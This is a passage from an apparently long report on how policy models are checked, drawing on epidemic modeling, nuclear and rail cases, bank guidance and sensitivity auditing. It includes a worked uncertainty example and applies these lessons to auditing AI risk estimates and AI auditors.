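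The vets could be right about the timing and the modelers about the benefit. Once R is below 1, each infected farm leads to R + R^2 + R^3 + … = R / (1 − R) further infections, which is nine farms if R is 0.9 but only about 2.3 if R is 0.7. A cull that started after the peak could therefore have prevented many infections in the epidemic's long tail, which lasted until September. The dates rule out the claim that the contiguous cull turned the epidemic around, but the cull may have shortened it.

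The modelers' own analysis shows that officials carried out the policy badly. The precautionary culls fell mostly on small sheep farms, although cattle farms were at higher risk. Tildesley and colleagues estimated that this poor targeting led to the loss of an extra 1,000 to 2,000 farms. Earlier analyses of the epidemic had not considered that the culls might be poorly targeted. The actual culls differed from the simulated ones, and nobody measured the effect until 2009.

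### What changed before 2020

The reviews that followed had more effect on livestock policy than on the use of models. The national plan had assumed an outbreak on ten farms, and the National Audit Office recommended planning for outbreaks of different sizes and for the wider economic effects of each control method. Britain's strategy for foot-and-mouth disease now requires a national ban on moving livestock at the start of any outbreak. The government also set up a secretariat for civil emergencies and, from 2008, published a register of national risks.

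King's ad hoc group was the forerunner of SAGE, which was formalized in 2009. Ferguson told the Covid-19 inquiry that the 2001 group often discussed the practical details of policy, whereas SAGE was meant to give scientific advice and leave policy and operations to others. This division of roles addressed the complaint that modelers were making policy, but it also meant that SAGE often did not know what ministers were trying to achieve.

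Sumption and colleagues concluded in 2020 that the government had not fully learned one lesson of 2001, to be open about which models it was using, what their assumptions were and how much weight it gave them. They also observed that dire forecasts from the same modeling group seemed to have had the most influence in both epidemics.

Ferguson disputes that Imperial dominated in 2020, saying none of the most important decisions rested on a single group's work. In the Netherlands, one institute did all the modeling for the government, and the country had substantially fewer deaths per head than the UK. Many things affect a country's death rate, but the comparison suggests that having more modeling groups doesn't guarantee better policy.

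### What the reviews of SAGE found

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *The UK response to covid-19* (2021) found that the government had been serious about taking scientific advice. In the Institute for Government's *Science advice in a crisis*, Sasse, Haddon and Nice (2020) thought that ministers had relied on SAGE too much and used it to fill a gap in their own strategy. Most previous crises had needed no more than five SAGE meetings, but by December 2020 the group had met more than 70 times on Covid-19.

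**Builders as advisers.** Ferguson and John Edmunds sat on SAGE, the committee that was supposed to question the modeling they supplied to it. SAGE left most of the checking to SPI-M-O, but every modeler on SAGE also belonged to SPI-M-O, whose meetings grew to more than 70 people. Everyone was exhausted, and Ferguson recalled that it could seem "churlish" to raise problems that a journal reviewer would have considered significant. He recommended separating the roles of modeler and adviser but thought complete separation might be impractical.

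SAGE did not publish the minutes of its first 34 meetings until May 2020, two months after the lockdown began. The committee criticized the early secrecy about who sat on SAGE and what evidence they had used, but welcomed the regular publication that followed. Sasse and colleagues found that the secrecy had created suspicions that the government never fully dispelled. Because only the scientific advice was published, readers could see when ministers departed from it but could not see the economic advice that might have explained why.

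Critics say SAGE drew on too narrow a range of expertise. The committee found a particular reliance on epidemiological modeling at the start, which it attributed to the lack of real-world data. Sasse and colleagues reported complaints that medical scientists and modelers still dominated SAGE at the expense of others, such as outside public health experts. Critics had made the same complaint after the 2009 swine flu pandemic.

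**Effects outside the model.** According to the committee, the government's assessment of the effects on jobs, education and mental health was much less transparent than its epidemiology. Economic policy also neglected epidemiology. In the summer of 2020 the Treasury designed Eat Out to Help Out, a subsidy for restaurant meals, without consulting the government's leading epidemiologists, and later studies associated it with increased transmission. Some people wanted economists on SAGE. Sasse and colleagues replied that this would not solve the problem, because combining scientific and economic advice is the Cabinet Office's job, not an outside committee's.

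**Updating and retirement.** On 31 October 2020, the day Johnson announced a second lockdown for England, the BBC obtained a leaked slide that presented the outputs of four modeling groups as forecasts. The groups had produced them as "reasonably bad" winter scenarios more than two weeks earlier, before the government introduced local restrictions, known as tiers. SAGE never considered the scenarios. Ferguson supported the lockdown but called this apparent use of old modeling problematic. More recent projections, which SAGE had seen on 28 October, still put hospital admissions above their April peak by mid-November, so the outdated scenarios probably did not lead to a wrong decision, but critics of the lockdown could easily attack them. Ferguson said SPI-M-O had no obvious way to make sure that anyone revised a model after others had criticized it.

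### Ethical review

*Should infectious disease modelling research be subject to ethics review?* (Green, 2023) argues that an ethics committee should examine policy modeling before publication. Universities normally require this review for research with human participants, which simulations don't have. Green replies that British universities have signed an agreement on research integrity that also requires care for the "beneficiaries" of research. Report 9 recommended restrictions on an entire population but said it did not consider their ethical or economic implications, and it had neither ethical review nor independent peer review. It took its fatality rate from a paper Ferguson had co-written, which had been online for three days and had not passed peer review either. A journal published that paper on 30 March, a week after the lockdown began.

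Critics usually object that review takes time. Green suggests a standing committee that could work quickly. At the epidemic's growth rate at the time, infections would have increased by about half during a two-day review. Officials could have used the results during the review, as they did in the days before Imperial published Report 9, but then the review would not have controlled the report's influence.

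Green also thinks reviewers should consider a team's record, and lists earlier projections by Ferguson and others that look far too high. But some of these were worst cases. In 2002 Ferguson and colleagues estimated between 50 and 50,000 human deaths from mad cow disease in beef, and the actual number was 177. The list also leaves out a projection that proved too low. Imperial's July 2020 worst-case scenario for the coming winter had more than 64,000 hospital deaths by the end of March, and the UK recorded about 85,000 Covid-19 deaths, partly because a more dangerous variant had appeared.

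The strongest case for the proposal is that a reviewer could have asked the Imperial team to give a range for its headline estimate, or to state prominently that it had not weighed the harms of its recommendation. Green goes much further and suggests that governments should base important decisions only on research with ethical approval, peer review, replication and a full analysis of risks and benefits. Hardly any evidence about Covid-19 met that standard in March 2020. Reviewers would not have examined the belief that people would not tolerate long restrictions, because nobody had published it as research.

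### Checks that silence advice

Some of the pressure on advisers in 2020 made them too quiet. In a radio interview on 12 February, Ferguson avoided saying outright that half a million Britons might die, for fear of sounding alarmist, and the interviewer worked out the number instead. Some of Sasse and colleagues' interviewees wondered whether SAGE members had censored their private advice to fit what ministers would support. Publishing advisers' names also did harm, because many received extensive abuse. These problems don't justify secrecy, but each new governance requirement makes volunteering an unwelcome estimate less attractive to unpaid academics.

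Discouraging models does not always lead to better evidence. The Commons committee found that the expansion of testing from April 2020 followed a target set by the health secretary rather than a scientific plan. As far as Ferguson knew, the government did not consult SAGE or SPI-M-O before it introduced the tiers in October. Imperial later estimated that the two lower tiers had reduced R by less than 7% and the top tier by 23%. Even a rough analysis beforehand might have shown ministers that the lower tiers would do little.

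### The same questions about AI

Conflicts of interest are more serious among AI developers than they were on SAGE. Ferguson's center had many public and charitable funders and sold nothing that a lockdown would make more valuable. An AI developer trains the AI model, tests it, reports how much computation it used, estimates its dangers and advises governments on the rules. The developer gains if investors believe its systems will soon be very powerful. It may lose if regulators decide they are dangerous, although strict rules can hurt its smaller rivals more than they hurt it. Officials therefore cannot correct for bias by assuming that every company exaggerates in the same direction.

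Independent forecasters have less money at stake but close ties to the companies and to one another, as the careers of Kokotajlo and Jurkovic show. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that forecasting attracts people who already fear AI, and the same could be true of the donors who pay for forecasts. Such ties are normal in a small field, as they were among British epidemic modelers, and they do not make an estimate wrong.

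The biggest difference is who holds the data. In 2001, the British government had the farm census and the case records. In 2020, public bodies held the hospital data, but Sasse and colleagues found that modelers struggled to get it because departments were unwilling to share it or doubted that they legally could. A minister could have solved that problem with an instruction. AI companies hold their own training records and internal test results, so a government needs their cooperation or a law. Publishing a forecaster's code allowed titotal to find the errors in *AI 2027*, but it does not help with inputs that only a company can see. Such inputs include METR's estimate of how much AI had sped up Anthropic's progress and the company's training figures.

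Governments also need staff who can judge the data once they have it. Ferguson blamed part of the confusion of roles on Public Health England, which could not supply enough analysis in early 2020 and left universities to fill the gap. A ministry without AI specialists would have to borrow them from developers or forecasting groups, and those specialists would then be assessing their colleagues' work. Experts who wrote about California's AI rules have already moved to the state's incident-reporting office and to Anthropic.

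Some complaints about epidemic models do not apply to AI forecasts. The AI Futures Project replaced its faulty simulation within a year and has since revised its dates every few months, so legislators, rather than the forecasters, have been slow to update. Ethical review would cover few AI forecasts, because companies and nonprofits produce most of them and the agreement Green relies on covers universities.

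Excluding everyone with ties to a developer would leave officials with few advisers who had seen the newest AI systems. Ferguson described a similar problem to the Covid-19 inquiry. He doubted that it could appoint a panel of independent scientific experts, because all the suitable people had taken part in the response.

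## Proposals for auditing policy models

A model audit is a check of a policy model by people who did not build it. It can range from a colleague rereading a spreadsheet to a year-long inquiry. Four schemes have been worked out in some detail, and they differ most in what happens when auditors find a fault.

| Scheme | What the auditors check | Who they are | When | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review of a US reactor risk study, 1977–78 | Method, data, statistics and summary | Seven scientists with differing views | 20 months after publication | Advice, which the regulator adopted |
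| UK civil service rules, since 2013 | All analysis, in proportion to its risk | Someone independent of the analyst | At every stage | A senior official answers for the result |
| US bank guidance, 2011–2026 | Models that banks rely on | Staff or consultants who did not build the model | Before use and at intervals | Bank examiners could object |
| Sensitivity auditing, since 2012 | Assumptions, framing and uncertainty | Experts from several fields and people affected | No fixed time | None |

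### The reactor risk study

Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, describes two estimates from the US Atomic Energy Commission's attempt in the 1960s to calculate the chance of a major reactor accident. A contractor with little operating data could say only that the chance was no higher than one in 500 per year of a reactor's operation. A second estimate ranged from one in 100 million down to one in 10 quadrillion. The highest and lowest figures differed by a factor of 20 trillion, and the commission published neither estimate.

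In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to try again to estimate the risk of reactor accidents. His team used fault trees, diagrams that trace how failures of pumps, valves and power supplies combine to cause an accident. Suppose a reactor has two emergency pumps, and each fails once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail once in 10,000. But if a fire or a shared manufacturing defect also disables both pumps once in 1,000, the chance of losing both is about one in 900. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and its probability is hard to estimate because it rarely happens.

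The study, WASH-1400, came out in October 1975. Its press release said that a person living near a nuclear plant had a one-in-five-billion chance per year of dying in a reactor accident. The executive summary compared reactors with dangers such as plane crashes, whose frequency is well known. According to Wellock, the idea for that comparison came from a commissioner who saw the study's value for public relations.

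After complaints from Congressman Morris Udall, the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. The *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) called the method used by Rasmussen's team sound but found the error bounds "greatly understated". The team had too little data, could not quantify common-cause failures and sometimes used the wrong statistics. Its calculations were so hard to follow that outsiders could barely review them. Lewis and colleagues could not tell whether the estimated accident probabilities were too high or too low. In an interview for The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis was sure only that Rasmussen's team had understated the uncertainty.

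In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1979) accepted the Lewis report's findings. It withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and said it did not regard the study's overall risk estimate as reliable. Staff could still use the study's estimates to compare reactor designs, but not as the main basis for any regulatory decision. They also had to identify past decisions that had relied on the study and enclose the Lewis report with every copy of the study they sent out.

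Ten weeks later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after its operators misread a small loss of coolant. Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks and human error contributed much of the risk, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that the regulator's priorities did not reflect this. The study's ranking of dangers was therefore valuable, and the audit had separated it from the headline number, which was not.

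The audit was slow, with more than three years passing between publication and the regulator's retraction. Some auditors also had ties to interested parties. One worked for the electricity industry's research institute, and another, Robert Budnitz, became a deputy director of research at the regulator a month before the group reported. But the group also included Frank von Hippel, who doubted that the method could ever show with confidence that meltdowns were very rare. The group was credible because its members had opposing interests, and such a group is much easier to assemble than one whose experts have no interests.

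### The rail franchise and the AQuA Book

Britain's rules for checking policy models followed an error in a railway contract. In 2012 the Department for Transport held a competition to run trains on the West Coast Main Line. Companies that run rail franchises have little money of their own, so the department wanted their parent companies to promise them a loan in case of financial trouble.

The Department for Transport's *Report of the Laidlaw Inquiry* (2012) explains that officials calculated the size of the loan with a policy model designed for a different purpose, which was to share the risk of economic ups and downs between the government and the operator. The model contained 500 economic scenarios, and the plan was to increase the loan until the operator went bust in no more than 4.4% of them, or 22. But the results were in constant prices, and nobody adjusted them for inflation, so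 the figures were nearly 50% too low. The model also assumed that revenue rose by 1.4% for each 1% of economic growth, while the department's guidance to bidders used 1.8%.

Officials did not give bidders the model because they feared a challenge to its assumptions, so the companies with the strongest motive to find the errors never saw it. A committee then departed from the published method, set the loan amounts itself and treated the bidders inconsistently. The department's outside lawyers raised concerns within days, but senior decision makers received inaccurate accounts of how the committee had set the amounts. In October, seven weeks after choosing a winner, the government cancelled the competition.

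Internal and external checks identified significant risks during the process, but the pressure to finish on time outweighed them. More checks of the same kind would not have helped much unless someone had the authority to postpone the deadline.

Nicholas Macpherson, the Treasury's most senior official, then reviewed how government models were checked. HM Treasury's *Review of quality assurance of Government analytical models* (2013) recommended that each important model have a single named owner. Advice that relied on the model would have to summarize how thoroughly it had been checked, and the owner would have to say if there had been no time for a proper check. The review also reported a widespread view that analysts should be able to refuse a request when they lack the time or data to produce a sound result.

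*The AQuA Book* turned these ideas into guidance in 2015. In the 2025 edition, the Government Analysis Function requires someone independent of the analyst to check every piece of analysis. A small calculation may need only a check by a colleague, while a complex and risky one may need an external audit. Analysts should keep a log that records each assumption, who made it, who approved it and how much it affects the result.

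The National Audit Office's *Financial modelling in government* (2022) assessed government modelling nine years after Macpherson's review. Departments listed 962 models as critical to their business, but they used at least six definitions of "critical", and no single body was responsible for standards. The public could find no information about 45 of the 75 models the auditors sampled. The second analyst who checked a model usually worked in the same team as the first. Departments mostly presented a single best estimate, and many did little analysis of uncertainty.

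The auditors also found an error of £800 million in one department's financial model and another of £45 million in a second. Nobody had independently verified either model. The department corrected both errors before publishing its accounts, because the National Audit Office, which works for Parliament, has the right to examine the books. This is good evidence that outside auditors with access find errors that internal rules miss. It is weaker evidence for auditing epidemic or AI forecasts, which have no accounts to reconcile.

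The European Commission relies more on openness and voluntary help. It describes its policy models in a public database called MIDAS, according to *Model support tools for Informed Decision Making*, and one of its centers helps interested teams with sensitivity analysis.

### The banks' record

American banks had a more demanding system. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance known as SR 11-7. Its central idea was "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people who understand the model, did not build it and have enough influence to get it changed. Banks were to keep a list of their models and test each one before use and regularly afterward.

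On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced that guidance with a document that keeps many of its principles but says that supervisors will not criticize banks for ignoring them. The new version, described in the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The agencies also withdrew the examiners' handbook on the subject, according to *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick.

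The new guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are changing too fast. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that this leaves bankers to sort out the risks themselves. The guidance also excludes simple arithmetic and rule-based processes with no statistical or economic theory behind them. By that definition, Carlsmith's multiplication of six probabilities would probably not count as a model, and neither would a compute threshold.

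Nobody can count the losses that the old system prevented, so its visible record is mostly failures. In January 2012, nine months after the guidance appeared, JPMorgan Chase's internal reviewers approved a new risk model for a large portfolio of trades, which roughly halved the reported risk. One of the model's spreadsheets divided by the sum of two numbers when the modeler had meant to divide by their average, which made price changes look half as large. The bank lost about $6 billion on the trades, and its own investigation found that the review had not been rigorous enough.

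In 2022, Silicon Valley Bank's models projected that rising interest rates would badly damage its earnings. Managers responded by assuming that depositors would leave their money in the bank for longer, which removed the projected damage. Depositors withdrew their money within days in March 2023, and the bank failed. In its review of the collapse, the Federal Reserve called the new assumption poorly supported.

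These cases support the objection that a checklist can give false approval. JPMorgan's traders could truthfully say that an independent group had reviewed the model. Similarly, the regulator said in 1975 that Rasmussen's team had carefully considered more than 1,800 pages of comments on the reactor study, but Lewis and colleagues later found that the team had ignored or evaded some of the best ones. A certificate is useful only if it records what the reviewers tested, what they found and what they left out.

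### Sensitivity auditing

Silicon Valley Bank's models could have passed any test of their arithmetic. Sensitivity auditing is a method for questioning the choices behind a calculation. Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues (2012), in *What do I make of your Latinorum?*, proposed it as an extension of sensitivity analysis, which takes the list of uncertain inputs as given. The title refers to the use of Latin by educated people to confuse everyone else. In plain terms, the seven rules are:

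1. Check whether the mathematics is there to inform or to impress.
2. Hunt for assumptions, including unstated ones.
3. Look for uncertainty that the modelers have hidden or exaggerated.
4. Test the most sensitive assumptions before critics do.
5. Let outsiders inspect the model.
6. Ask whether the model answers the right question, and who loses if it does not.
7. Vary all the uncertain inputs together, not one at a time.

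A Dutch case shows how the second rule works. The government asked its public health institute how many cases of childhood leukemia overhead power lines would cause if the statistical link between them was causal. The institute calculated 0.4 to 0.5 extra cases a year, out of about 110. Other researchers later found 35 assumptions in the calculation, some of them unstated. At a workshop that included experts from the institute, they ranked the assumptions by importance and scored the evidence for each. The most influential assumptions tended to have the weakest support. The most troublesome ones were in figures the institute had borrowed from epidemiologists, not in its own calculations.

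The audit showed that "0.5 cases a year" was a scenario that depended above all on a causal link the government had told the institute to assume. It did not produce a better estimate, but a minister deciding whether to move power lines would learn more from this finding than from a more precise number.

*Sensitivity auditing* (Lo Piano, Sheikholeslami and colleagues, 2023) applied the rules to PISA, the international test of 15-year-olds that governments use to compare their schools. The organizers publish a margin of error for each country's score. But in some countries they excluded more pupils than their own 5% limit allows, such as recent immigrants and those with special needs, and the margin of error does not cover the resulting bias.

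In June 2020, 22 scholars, including Porter, condensed similar ideas into a manifesto, *Five ways to ensure that models serve society* (Saltelli, Bammer et al., 2020). They asked modelers to be open about their assumptions, the limits of complexity, their own interests, the consequences of publishing a number, and what they do not know. Their best example is a model of the risk from burying nuclear waste at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. It had 286 parts and thousands of inputs, but this detail was irrelevant because nobody knew within a factor of 1,000 how long water would take to seep down to the waste.

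The manifesto relies on social norms and presents no evidence that audited models lead to better decisions. Critics can also abuse the method. Lo Piano and colleagues point out that people sometimes exaggerate uncertainty to defeat a regulator's assessment, and a determined critic could find 35 assumptions in almost any policy model. An audit is fairer if it also examines the alternative, including the unwritten assumptions behind doing nothing.

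### A worked audit

An invented example shows how much an auditor can learn with a calculator. Suppose a ministry hears that criminals using a new AI tool will cause $20 million of damage a year. The analysts multiplied three estimates:

expected harm = attempts × success rate × damage per success

= 1,000 × 2% × $1 million = $20 million

The auditor asks the analysts how sure they are of each input. They treat each input as lognormal, meaning its logarithm follows a bell curve, so the true value is as likely to be more than double the estimate as less than half of it. The log standard deviation, s, measures the width of that curve. The 90% range runs from the central estimate divided by exp(1.645 × s) to the central estimate multiplied by that factor.

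| Quantity | Central estimate | s | 90% range | Variance (s²) | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 1,000 | 0.5 | 440 to 2,280 | 0.25 | 7% |
| Success rate | 2% | 1.0 | 0.4% to 10% | 1.00 | 29% |
| Damage per success | $1 million | 1.5 | $85,000 to $11.8 million | 2.25 | 64% |
| Expected harm | $20 million | 1.87 | $0.9 million to $434 million | 3.50 | 100% |

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so if the errors in the three inputs are independent, their variances add up to 3.5. The standard deviation is the square root of that, 1.87, and exp(1.645 × 1.87) is about 22. The 90% range for expected harm therefore extends a factor of 22 on either side of $20 million.

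A report that gave only the $20 million would hide that range and the difference between the median and the average. The $20 million is the median. The average is higher because the worst possibilities are so much larger than the rest. For a lognormal quantity, the average equals the median multiplied by exp(variance / 2), which here is 20 × exp(1.75), or about $115 million. If the ministry acts only on harms above $100 million a year, the reported figure would give it no reason to act. Yet there is about a 20% chance that the harm exceeds that threshold, and the average, which the decision rule p × L > A uses, exceeds it too.

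An auditor can use the shares of variance to decide which inputs to examine most closely. If the analysts learned the exact number of attempts, the range would narrow only from 22-fold to 19-fold. If they learned the exact damage per success, it would narrow to about sixfold. Attempts are often the easiest of the three inputs to count, so analysts may put most of their effort into the input that contributes least to the uncertainty.

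An auditor should also question the assumption that the errors are independent. If skilled criminals both succeed more often and do more damage, errors in the estimates of success and damage will tend to go in the same direction. A correlation of 0.5 between these errors widens the range from 22-fold to about 40-fold. The values of s are also opinions, so the auditor needs to ask where the analysts got them.

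### Auditing an AI system and auditing its risk estimate

Most proposed AI audits test what the AI system can do, such as whether it can break into a network. Auditors of a risk estimate check whether those test results justify a claim about harm. In the example above, testing the AI tool could reveal only the success rate, not how many criminals would use the tool or how much damage each success would do. Even a perfect test would therefore narrow the range only from 22-fold to about 13-fold.

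The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, covers both. It is voluntary, but developers can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the code, developers of the most powerful AI models commit to testing them, normally with independent outside evaluators. They also commit to describing how each serious risk could lead to harm and estimating its probability and severity, whether as a number, a category or a description in words. Developers send their reasoning to the Commission's AI Office, which can audit it. The office can check much more of that reasoning if a developer supplies three inputs with ranges than if it only describes a risk as "low".

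SaferAI, a French nonprofit, published a set of numerical models of this kind in December 2025. They cover nine types of AI-assisted cyberattack and break each into steps. For each type, SaferAI's researchers estimated how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. Human experts supplied some estimates and AI models imitating experts supplied others, based partly on scores in hacking tests. The researchers then combined the estimates by repeatedly drawing random values from their ranges.

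As with Carlsmith's six premises, a critic can dispute one input and recalculate the result. But most of the inputs are opinions, and nobody knows how well scores in hacking tests predict success against real targets. The simulated experts are also hard to audit, because an auditor cannot easily see why an AI model gave a particular answer.

The regulator let its staff use the reactor study to compare designs but not rely on its absolute probabilities. That seems a sensible limit for AI risk models too. They may show which step of an attack AI makes easiest, and so where defenders should spend their money, long before anyone can trust their estimates of total risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, a 2024 paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), similarly recommended that developers use risk estimates to help set limits on capabilities, and then rely mainly on those limits,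 because capabilities are easier to measure.

Two California bills introduced in 2025 dealt with AI auditors. As introduced, SB 813 would let private organizations approved by the state's Attorney General certify AI developers, giving those developers some protection in lawsuits over harm. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register with the state and would let people report auditors' misconduct. Both bills concern AI systems and their developers, not the calculations behind a risk estimate.

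SB 813 raises the problem of auditors who depend on the companies they audit. A certifier that refuses too many developers will lose business to one that is more lenient, and the legal protection makes a lenient certificate more valuable. Credit-rating agencies faced the same incentive before the 2008 financial crisis, when the banks that created mortgage securities paid for their ratings. Registration would help expose dishonest auditors, but it would not remove the incentive to be lenient. The state could remove it by choosing the auditor itself and charging the developer.

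An audit can be sound even when the audited body pays for it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission paid for the Lewis review of the reactor study three years after praising that study. But members of Congress were watching, the review group included critics, and its findings were public. A private certificate that a developer can obtain without publishing the evidence would have none of those safeguards.

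### Checks that could run in days

The usual objection to audits in an emergency, that they take too long, is true of the most thorough ones. The Lewis review lasted 14 months, and Eglen's certificate for Imperial's code came more than ten weeks after Report 9. But a competent analyst could have quickly found several of the errors in the best-known cases. The times below are rough estimates.

| Check | Time | What it would have shown |
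|---|---|---|
| Recalculate the headline figure by hand, using the full range of the main input | An hour | Imperial's 510,000 deaths could have been 230,000 or 790,000 |
| Check the units, including whether prices allow for inflation | An hour | The rail loans were far too small |
| Add up the categories behind a percentage | An hour | The 80% ransomware figure counted every attack by the listed gangs |
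| Ask whether anyone besides the author has seen the data | A day | Nobody could vouch for the data in the MIT discovery paper |
| List the assumptions and who chose each one | A day or two | IHME's peak dates depended heavily on Wuhan |
| Compare recent forecasts with what happened | A day or two, once forecasts exist | IHME's next-day ranges were too narrow |
| Vary the main inputs of a simple model together | A day or two | A single figure can hide a 22-fold range |

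A full sensitivity analysis of a large simulation such as CovidSim would take longer, and so would checks that need the original code, new data or a workshop of outside experts.

Officials can use a policy model while someone else checks it, as long as they hear about any problems. In March 2020, a quick check of Report 9 would have widened the estimate of deaths without changing the conclusion that mitigation would overwhelm hospitals. Comparing IHME's forecasts with actual deaths for a week would have helped more, because hospital managers were using the forecast ranges to plan for beds.

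The harder task is getting the result of the check to the decision-makers. In the rail competition, lawyers saw part of the problem within days, but the minister still approved the award based on inaccurate reports. Macpherson's rule that advice to ministers should describe the checking would partly address this, and it takes little enough effort to follow in an emergency. If there was no time to check anything, officials can say so in one sentence under the chart.
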